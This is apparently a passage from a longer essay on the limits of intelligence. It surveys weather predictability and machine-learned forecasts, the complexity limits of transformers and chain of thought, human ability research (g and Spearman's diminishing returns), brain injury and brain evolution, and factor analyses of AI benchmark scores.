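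In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is an absolute limit to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Air moves in eddies of many sizes, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. In his model, cumulus clouds were predictable about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days and the largest patterns a few weeks. Better instruments would remove the errors in medium-sized eddies, but errors would remain in smaller ones, where they would grow faster and then spread to the larger eddies.

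Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give a short version of this argument, which they credit to Lilly. An error in eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in roughly the time the smaller ones take to turn over. In the standard theory of turbulence, eddies half as large turn over in about 0.63 of the time. If the largest take *T*₀, then an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the largest scale after

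$$T = T_0(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) \approx 2.7\,T_0$$

As an illustration, if *T*₀ were five days, forecasters who could observe only the largest scale would get a five-day forecast. Observing the next scale down as well would give them about eight days, and a third scale about ten. Ten scales would give them 13.4 days, and no amount of further detail would get them past 13.5, a ceiling like System B's.

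In theory, extreme precision could extend the forecast past this limit, because at very small scales viscosity smooths the flow and errors again double at a fixed rate. For an ordinary wind, Valadão and colleagues' formula implies that extending the forecast by one turnover of the largest eddies would require an initial error with over 13,000 zeros after the decimal point. The random motion of molecules would spoil the forecast long before that.

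Lorenz (1975) wrote in *Climatic Predictability* that errors in the smallest atmospheric motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have produced errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed in larger weather patterns, and these errors then double every three days. He inferred an "absolute limit of a few weeks" for day-to-day forecasts. He did not extend this limit to averages, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal, because these may depend on slowly changing conditions like sea temperature.

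The argument's weak point is the 0.63. If small eddies carried less energy and took as long to turn over as large ones, every term in the sum would equal 1 and the total would have no limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection to the 1969 model, that the energy distribution Lorenz emphasised does not fit his two-dimensional equations. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also suggested that large-scale errors, and not only errors that spread up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather.

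*Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces the customary two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, rather than to Lorenz's theory. The report found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Other early estimates were 7 and 10 days, according to *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019). More detailed models have since given somewhat longer limits, about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. Almost all of these figures come from running a model twice from slightly different starting states, so they depend on how well the model simulates the atmosphere.

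### Weather models that learn from data

Machine-learned weather models have given researchers a new way to test the limit. These networks learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used one such network, GraphCast, to test whether any starting state would produce a good forecast beyond two weeks. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted the numbers. They repeated this many times.

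They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, optimising each over 14 days. The ten-day forecast error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they extended the search to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill until day 27.5 and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being predicted. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21% at four days, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could accept only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference. The longer search also required arithmetic with more digits, because a longer forecast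 needs finer adjustments to the starting state, and no instrument measures the air that precisely.

They answer that the starting states contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather those states had to reproduce, and that the average adjustment makes physical sense because it strengthens the tropical circulation. They think the simplest explanation is that small-scale errors only weakly affect large-scale weather, which would make Lorenz's limit too strict.

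But these models seem to lack the process that Lorenz thought responsible for the limit. In physics-based simulations, tiny errors affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. In *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced this in a physically consistent way. In some models, errors did not grow rapidly at first, while in others the growth came from numerical noise.

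In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the gap to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They ran the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24 hours, 6 hours, 3 hours or 1 hour. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in a physical simulation, and useful forecasts lasted only 2 days. Some of that loss may arise because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and can add a mistake each time. But they found the same pattern in a simple artificial system whose training data they could control exactly. Networks trained on all of its variables at the finest time step behaved more like the system itself but made errors about seven times as large.

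They conclude that the networks learn the average influence of small motions on large ones without inheriting the rapid growth of small errors. This helps explain how 40 years of data can be enough, when one earlier estimate put the requirement at 10³⁰ years. That estimate, which people had taken for a limit on learning from data, applied only to the method it assumed, in which a forecaster searches the records for a day resembling today and copies what followed.

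So the limit on forecasting large-scale weather is uncertain, and Vonich and Hakim's result is suggestive but far from decisive. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, measurement errors currently matter much more than the butterfly effect. A superintelligence with better instruments might extend forecasts from today's nine or ten days to two weeks, or conceivably to a month. If Lorenz was even roughly right, even a superintelligence could not tell us whether it will rain on a given day next year. Machine forecasts may already be close to the limit, and they are far better than what a person could predict by looking at the sky.

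### What a transformer can do in one pass

The halting problem applies to every computer, but researchers have also found limits specific to a single design. A transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, passes text through a fixed number of layers and processes all the words in a layer at the same time. This makes it quick to train, but if it has to answer in a single pass, a long problem gets no more layers than a short one.

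If somebody flips a light switch 1,001 times, we don't need to follow each flip to know the result, because an odd number of flips always reverses the switch. But if somebody rearranges a row of five differently coloured cups by following a long list of instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth", the order of the instructions matters, and nobody knows a way to work out the final arrangement just by counting.

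A network could take a shortcut by combining swaps in parallel, merging the first two into one rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on. One round turns 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements, and ten rounds reduce the whole list to one. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a long enough list will need more rounds than any given network has layers.

Computer scientists describe the difference with two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve if its components can count how many of their inputs are on. NC¹ contains the problems that a circuit of simpler, two-input components can solve if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the pairing method. In both cases, the circuit's size must stay within reasonable bounds. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. If a TC⁰ circuit could follow swaps of five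 objects, the two classes would be the same. Most researchers think they differ, but no one has proved it. Fixed-depth circuits can follow swaps of four or fewer objects.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that essentially all known results place one-pass transformers inside TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no amount of training will let a one-pass transformer of fixed depth follow arbitrarily long lists of swaps. But if each layer could carry out one round of pairing, 40 layers would be enough for about a trillion swaps, so the theorem is unlikely to explain a real model's mistake on a list of 12.

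The remedy is to let the model write down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. After each swap, it writes the current order of the cups. On the next pass, it needs only that order and the next instruction to work out the new order, which is easy however long the list is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve the five-object problem with a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

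How much a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain is small if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can solve any problem that can be solved by keeping track of a fixed number of states, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups. If it can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists regard as efficiently solvable, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program, so the only problems it cannot solve are those that no computer can solve, such as the halting problem.

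Recurrence also works. A looped transformer passes its output back through the same layers several times before it answers, without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can match the deterministic computations of a chain of thought in the same number of rounds, and can do more when the number of rounds is logarithmic. The pairing method suggests why, since a looped transformer can combine all the pairs in a round at once, while a written chain adds one piece at a time.

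If the assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹ is right, the one-pass limit is a qualitative barrier. More data and wider layers don't remove it, but changing the procedure does. The limit is also unrelated to human-level intelligence. A child can follow the cups by moving them one at a time, but a person who had to name the final order after a single glance at a long list would probably fail too.

These proofs concern what a network could compute with ideal settings, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model can keep track of a ball in a shell game.

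## Evidence from human ability tests, brain injury and brain evolution

Proofs about computation don't establish how abilities are related in an actual mind. Psychologists have studied this in humans for more than a century, mainly by giving many tests to large groups of people and comparing the scores.

### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Their marks in classics and music, for instance, had a correlation of 0.63, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Later researchers have found positive correlations in nearly every varied set of mental tests. Spearman explained this by proposing that every test draws on a single general ability, which he called *g*, and on an ability specific to that test.

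To extract *g*, psychologists estimate each test's loading, which is its correlation with *g*. If *g* is all that two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. The loading of vocabulary is then

$$\lambda_V = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42}} = 0.8$$

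and the loadings of arithmetic and puzzles are 0.7 and 0.6. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that *g* accounts for, here 64%, 49% and 36%. With a larger set of tests, software finds the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations. *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

Three positive correlations nearly always allow such a solution, so they can't test Spearman's theory. Four tests can, because the theory then requires that

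$$r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

where *r*₁₃ is the correlation between the first test and the third, and so on. Real sets of tests break this rule. Two verbal tests, for example, correlate more strongly than *g* alone would predict. Most psychologists now place several narrower abilities beneath *g*.

The correlations also don't show what causes them. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that they could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 independent elements and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 25 of their 50 elements, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, and the calculation above would produce a strong *g*. Researchers can't distinguish Spearman's theory from Thomson's using statistics on test scores alone. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025)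 describes another theory, mutualism, which holds that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more from science lessons.

Whatever its cause, *g* describes differences among people. IQ points rank people, as places in a race do, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. A capacity that everyone has in full can't contribute to *g*, because it produces no differences in scores. Almost every adult knows that hidden objects still exist, so adult test scores can't show how far other abilities depend on this knowledge.

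### Spearman's "law of diminishing returns"

In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman compared 78 ordinary children with 22 who had learning disabilities. The average correlation among their test scores was 0.47 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. He called this a law of diminishing returns. He wrote that the more *g* a person has, "the less advantage accrues to his ability from further increments in it" (quoted in Fogarty and Stankov, 1995, *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*).

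Interest in the pattern had faded by 1989, when Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found it again. They divided the people whose scores had set the norms for the Wechsler intelligence tests into five ability levels. The tests correlated with one another about twice as strongly at the lowest level as at the highest. They suggested that a fault in some central mental process holds back everything a person does, whereas people without such a fault can be good at one thing and poor at another.

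Spearman's name for the pattern is misleading. The data show how closely abilities go together, which is relevant to whether intelligence is one quantity, but they don't directly show how much each gain in *g* is worth. A correlation can fall because extra *g* adds less to a score, or because other influences on the score vary more, and only the first would be a diminishing return. Even that could depend on the test, because if the last few questions are much harder than the rest, an able person needs a bigger improvement to gain another mark.

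*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century and found that both correlations and loadings fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed 51 studies with sound methods, covering 264,300 people, and most of the results supported this pattern. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) found it at every age among 4,129 people who took the German Wechsler tests, most strongly in young adults.

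The effect is fairly small. When researchers split 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their scores in verbal reasoning, a single component accounted for 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* combined data on 42,207 German children and adolescents and estimated a coefficient of −0.046 for the effect of ability on loadings. If we read this as the change in loading for each standard deviation of *g* (15 IQ points), a test with an average loading of 0.60 would behave like this:

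| Level of *g* | Loading | Correlation between two such tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points below average | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 15 points above | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 30 points above | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Some of this may come from the tests themselves. Fogarty and Stankov compared the usual studies to a weightlifting contest with moderate weights, where all the strong competitors succeed and nobody can tell who is strongest. If a test is too easy for able people, it hides the differences among them and so lowers the correlations. They gave harder tasks to 25 boys of high ability and 20 of low ability, including pairs of tasks to do at the same time, and the scores correlated more strongly in the high-ability group. In a second experiment, they used speed tests that were easy for everyone, and the correlations were the same in both groups. These samples are too small to settle much.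 With 25 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.75.

Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, found that slightly lopsided distributions of scores, well within the range that researchers usually ignore, could produce the pattern in simulated data that contained no real effect, or reverse it. Sorjonen and Melin showed in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (2020) that illness, low motivation or trouble with the language of the test can have a similar result. This is presumably because such problems lower all of a person's scores at once.

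Newer methods let the loadings vary continuously with ability, but they don't fully solve the problem. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) tested one of these methods on three artificial data sets that resembled the scores of 11,335 recruits to a military school. They built a real effect into the first, gave the second too many easy questions, and selected the people in the third unevenly. The method showed falling loadings in all three, with the steepest fall in the third, which contained no real effect.

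Negative results have also been hard to interpret. A common modern standard requires both that estimated *g* has a longer tail of low scores than of high ones and that high scorers' results are harder to predict from *g*. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance and variance* (Sorjonen, Madison and Melin, 2021) tested both criteria on intelligence tests, reaction times, incomes and Olympic decathlon results. Whether people with higher averages were more or less consistent affected the two criteria in opposite directions, so data that met one tended to fail the other. Only about 1.3% of the subsamples, weighted by size, met both. Researchers who require both criteria could therefore miss a real effect.

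Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, adjusted the test scores of British twins to remove skew. *g* still accounted for more of the variation among low scorers than among high scorers at ages 7, 9 and 10, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The large German studies are stronger evidence because their samples represent the population. Human abilities are probably slightly less correlated at higher levels, which gives some support to those who doubt that intelligence is one quantity. But nothing in these data suggests that people near the top are close to a limit. If the loading in the table kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero only at 13 standard deviations above the average, which is higher than anyone scores.

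### Whether more ability keeps helping

Another way to look for diminishing returns is to see whether the most able people achieve more than those just below them. Ordinary tests are often too easy to tell the two groups apart. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which avoided this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students about four years older.

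In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) followed 1,975 participants from the top 1% in ability for 20 years. The top quarter of this group earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter, had higher incomes, and were more likely to win tenure at a leading university. Another team followed 320 children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000. These children pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

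The study helped some participants move through school faster, and a high score at 12 may itself create opportunities, so ability may not explain the whole difference. The participants also came from talent searches, not from a representative sample.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) combined four long-running studies with representative samples, covering 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. The earliest study began in 1957. The paper compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, and tested whether a curve fitted the data for each outcome better than a straight line. On average, the curve accounted for an extra 0.1% of the variation. The paper found no point beyond which higher scores stopped helping, and no sign that higher scores did harm.

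This is good evidence against the popular claim that ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. It is weaker at the extreme, because a representative sample of that size should include only about 65 people with IQs above 145. It also can't show that returns to intelligence are constant. Test scores rank people, and a straight-line relationship with rank might be curved if we could measure amounts of intelligence. Many of the outcomes also depend on competition, so a small difference in ability can lead to a big difference in reward. For example, if two candidates apply for one professorship, the slightly better one may get it.

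### Abilities that brain damage can separate

A person may lose one ability and keep another, even if the two are correlated across the population. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation. Similarly, expensive cars tend to have both powerful engines and good brakes, but a car's brakes can fail while its engine still works.

*Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (Vargha-Khadem et al., 1997) describes three young people with damage to both hippocampi, parts of the brain that help form memories. The damage occurred at birth in one, by age 4 in another and at age 9 in the third. None could reliably remember what had happened earlier that day or find their way around familiar places. Yet all three attended ordinary schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were average or a little below.

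The early onset matters because an adult who loses a capacity may keep abilities that the capacity helped to build. The child with damage from birth never had a normal memory for events, so learning to read and acquiring ordinary knowledge can't require one. However, the damage was partial, and what remained of the hippocampus may have helped.

In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied Christopher, a man who could read, write or converse in some 15 to 20 languages. His scores on nonverbal intelligence tests ranged from about 40 to 75. He couldn't look after himself and never managed to learn noughts and crosses. Of these cases, his is the closest to a very capable system with a basic gap, although his great strength was limited to languages.

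A single case like this may mean only that one task is harder than another. Researchers can rule that out if they find a second person with the opposite pattern. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but still recognise most objects. In *What Is Special about Face Recognition?*, Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997) described a patient, C.K., who had great trouble recognising everyday objects after a head injury but recognised faces normally. The first pattern therefore can't be explained just by faces being harder to recognise than objects.

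These cases prove that, in the human brain, some abilities can exist without others that usually accompany them. They therefore refute any general rule, for humans or machines, that a mind with one must have the other. But we can't tell from these cases which gaps a particular machine will have, or whether more training would fill them. A machine could also have only one of two abilities that a stroke destroys together, since the two may merely depend on neighbouring tissue or the same blood vessel.

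### What a larger brain costs

If intelligence is so useful, why haven't people evolved to be cleverer? *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American report by the science writer Douglas Fox, collected physical reasons why larger or denser brains bring diminishing returns.

Energy is one constraint on brain size. The human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the calories we burn at rest, and in newborns the figure is 65%. Communication between cells accounts for 80% of the cortex's energy use.

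Distance makes communication harder. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40% faster. If a brain doubled in length, width and height, signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, which would require axons four times as wide. Each axon would also be twice as long, so it would take up 32 times the space in a brain only eight times as large. Fatty insulation around axons eases the problem, but larger brains still have slower communication and relatively fewer long connections, and wiring takes up a larger share of their volume.

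Shrinking neurons makes their signals noisier. Neurons produce signals with tiny valves called ion channels, which heat can open at random. A large axon has so many channels that these random openings don't matter. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one random opening can trigger a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second. Slightly thinner ones would send more than 100 a second.

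Laughlin told Fox that he doubted there was a hard limit on brain function like the speed of light. He thought diminishing returns were more likely, with each further investment in the brain becoming less worthwhile.

In primates, evolution reduced the brain mass needed for each added neuron. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more neurons, because its neurons are larger. Primate neurons stay small as brains get bigger, so twice the mass holds roughly twice as many. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain. A biologist who had studied only rodents might have concluded that no land animal could carry 100 billion neurons.

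There may be few such improvements left. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth pointed out to Fox that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, yet use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, it may be close to the best available. But all of these brains are made of neurons, so at most this shows that neurons have little room for improvement.

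### What we can infer from where evolution stopped

Hills and Hertwig (2011), in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, argued that evolution has left us with trade-offs that make simple cognitive improvements unlikely. Drugs that sharpen attention, for example, tend to help people who concentrate poorly but can impair those who already concentrate well. A stronger memory might also preserve traumatic events that a person would be better off forgetting, and a baby with a larger head would have more trouble passing through its mother's pelvis. Some people go further and infer that evolution stopped increasing human intelligence when more of it no longer brought any benefit.

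Brains can stop growing over evolution even if the benefits of extra size don't diminish, because natural selection also depends on the disadvantages of a larger brain. Suppose every additional 100 grams of brain adds 10 units of reproductive success, while the disadvantages take away 4 units for the first addition, then 7, 10, 13 and so on. Brains would stop growing after the second or third addition, although each addition brought the same benefit. If food became so plentiful that the losses halved, growth would continue to the sixth. We therefore can't infer from the stopping point alone whether the benefits shrank or the disadvantages grew. People also differ widely in ability although their brains are similar in size and use similar amounts of energy, so evolution doesn't seem to have brought everyone to a common limit.

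In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. He argued that if each increase had helped much less than the last, the drawbacks would soon have outweighed the benefits and the growth would have stopped. He suggested that improvements in how the brain worked had made additional neurons more useful, so each kind of progress promoted the other.

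Steady growth is evidence against returns that collapse just above the level of an ape. It is weaker evidence that returns did not fall, because Yudkowsky's inference also depends on the biological demands of that growth. Meat and cooking may have made calories easier to get. Competition with other clever people may have made intelligence more valuable for getting mates or allies without making it more useful for anything else. His argument also covers only the range between apes and us, and we can't assume that the trend would have continued.

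Many anthropologists think both sides give individual intelligence too much credit, and that people dominate other animals mainly because each generation inherits and adds to the discoveries of earlier ones. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since many of the apes were adults and the experimenters were human, but it suggests that children start with an advantage in learning from others and only later surpass apes in most other things.

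The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives another example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers gathered the same plant, nardoo, but didn't prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and they died. Intelligence wasn't enough for them to work out in time what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations.

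If culture explains most of our success, we can't treat the difference between apes and people as the return on a larger brain. This weakens Bostrom's argument, which Davis disputed, that a modest increase in intelligence brought an enormous increase in power. Culture might also explain why our brains grew without steady returns to thinking alone, because the more there was to learn from others, the more a good learner gained. But the cultural account offers little reassurance about machines, since they can learn from the written record too. A machine can also pass on what it has learned by copying itself, whereas people have to teach every child from the beginning.

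The physical limits on brains come mostly from their materials and the body's energy supply. A resting person uses about 100 watts, including about 20 for the brain. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and the birth canal doesn't limit its size. Its signals also travel far faster than those in axons. The point at which neurons came to require too many resources therefore doesn't show where silicon will, though these differences don't guarantee that a data centre is more intelligent than a brain.

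Fox noted that the same trade-off between information, noise and energy applies to transistors, and that at about 10 nanometres the chance presence or absence of a single boron atom would make the transistors of 2011 unpredictable. Chipmakers have since changed the shape of the transistor, a kind of redesign that evolution can't attempt with neurons. But large computers still spend much of their time and energy moving data from one part to another.

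## Whether AI abilities rise together

Kelly's forecast that no single machine will beat people at everything depends on how closely abilities are correlated in machines. Researchers can measure this with Spearman's method, treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. If models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at history and programming, their scores will have a strong common factor.

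### Factor studies of AI models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. The analysis found only one other factor, a weaker one shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

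Part of the difference from humans arises because people get tired and distracted, which makes their scores less reliable and lowers the correlations. Correcting for this with Ilić and Gignac's reliability figures raises the average correlation to about 0.6 for humans and about 0.75 for models, so this noise accounts for nearly half of the difference.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) used the same regularity to make forecasts. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its computing power, size or data. Researchers often fit one using only three to five models from a single family, because families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. Ruan and colleagues instead summarised each model's benchmark scores in a few numbers and used those as a measure of capability, which let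 them combine many families in one formula.

The research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single score, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model but reports that it predicts most benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in the same data using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, and models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all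 versions of Anthropic's Claude.

More recent studies have used newer models and other tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took its scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own model tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the company's July 2026 leaderboard, including four benchmarks that imitate paid work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used five popular tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

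| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation, first dimension | Other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Knowledge and reading |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Up to 39 | About 50% | Computer tasks against vision and mathematics |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | None |
| Zhu | 96 model settings | 12 | 79% | None under the main rule |
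| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% | None |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | Fluent execution against reasoning (7%) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and methods. The highest percentage comes from the smallest set of tests, two of which covered mathematics.

Some researchers find more factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models in which the average correlation was only 0.56 and reasoning, comprehension and language modelling were separate factors. Another team found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu notes that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep, while the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the differing counts to sets of tests that are too narrow.

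A strict rule can also miss real structure. Under Zhu's rule, the four work benchmarks formed no factor of their own. But when Zhu predicted the scores on each work benchmark from the other benchmarks, a single average explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, and the single average did better than the three factors when the predictions used decision trees, although those methods fitted the data less well. One number seems to describe these models well but not completely.

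### A common factor without a common ability

Epoch's analysis gives two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who raise it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but new models still improve at everything because customers want all of the abilities. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

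Suppose developers raise two unrelated skills separately, each by 10 points a year. Models released at the same time differ from their average by about 5 points on each skill, and those that are good at one are no more likely to be good at the other. If we test models released steadily over four years, the two skills will correlate at 0.84, because newer models are better at both. If we test only models from one year, the correlation will be 0.25. With ten such skills, the first principal component would account for 86% of the variation in the four-year sample and 33% in the one-year sample, even though none of these models has any general ability.

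Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own comparison of benchmarks, where the median correlation was 0.73. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

Release date predicted about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. When Zhu removed the part of every score that release date could predict, this factor's share of the variation common to several tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is small, so the true change could be anywhere from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. According to Zhu, Kearns made a similar correction for model size on an older leaderboard, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Newer and larger models are more capable, so these corrections remove some real improvement. They may also leave other shared influences in place, because models of the same age and size often learn from similar text by similar methods.

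Many models are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing their names. They got similar results with looser filters. But a slightly retrained model with a new name could pass all of these filters. If hundreds of models descend from a few originals, the general factor may partly reflect which original each one came from.

The tests can be just as closely related. Ilić and Gignac's three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test, and none of the 12 tests covered spatial ability. They accept that this may have inflated the general factor, but note that even a purely verbal set of human tests has an average correlation of only 0.55 to 0.60.

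Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, although training on such data could also improve other skills.

Progress would cost less in a deep world, where a single advance would raise many abilities at once, than in a contingent world, where developers would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. Broad improvement in a contingent world would last only as long as the investment did. To help tell which world we live in, Epoch suggests giving models an unusual test they haven't trained for and seeing whether the scores follow the general pattern.

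### Jagged profiles

People often call AI abilities "jagged". *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "jagged frontier" to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found in a field experiment that AI assistance improved people's work on some tasks and made it worse on others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) notes that Gans credits the related term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

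Even when two abilities are highly correlated across models, a model can be relatively better at one than the other. Mathur and colleagues asked 30 versions of 19 models to give as many different ideas as they could in answer to scientific questions. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on general questions, which leaves about 42% of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, with Anthropic's doing relatively better on the scientific questions and OpenAI's on the general ones.

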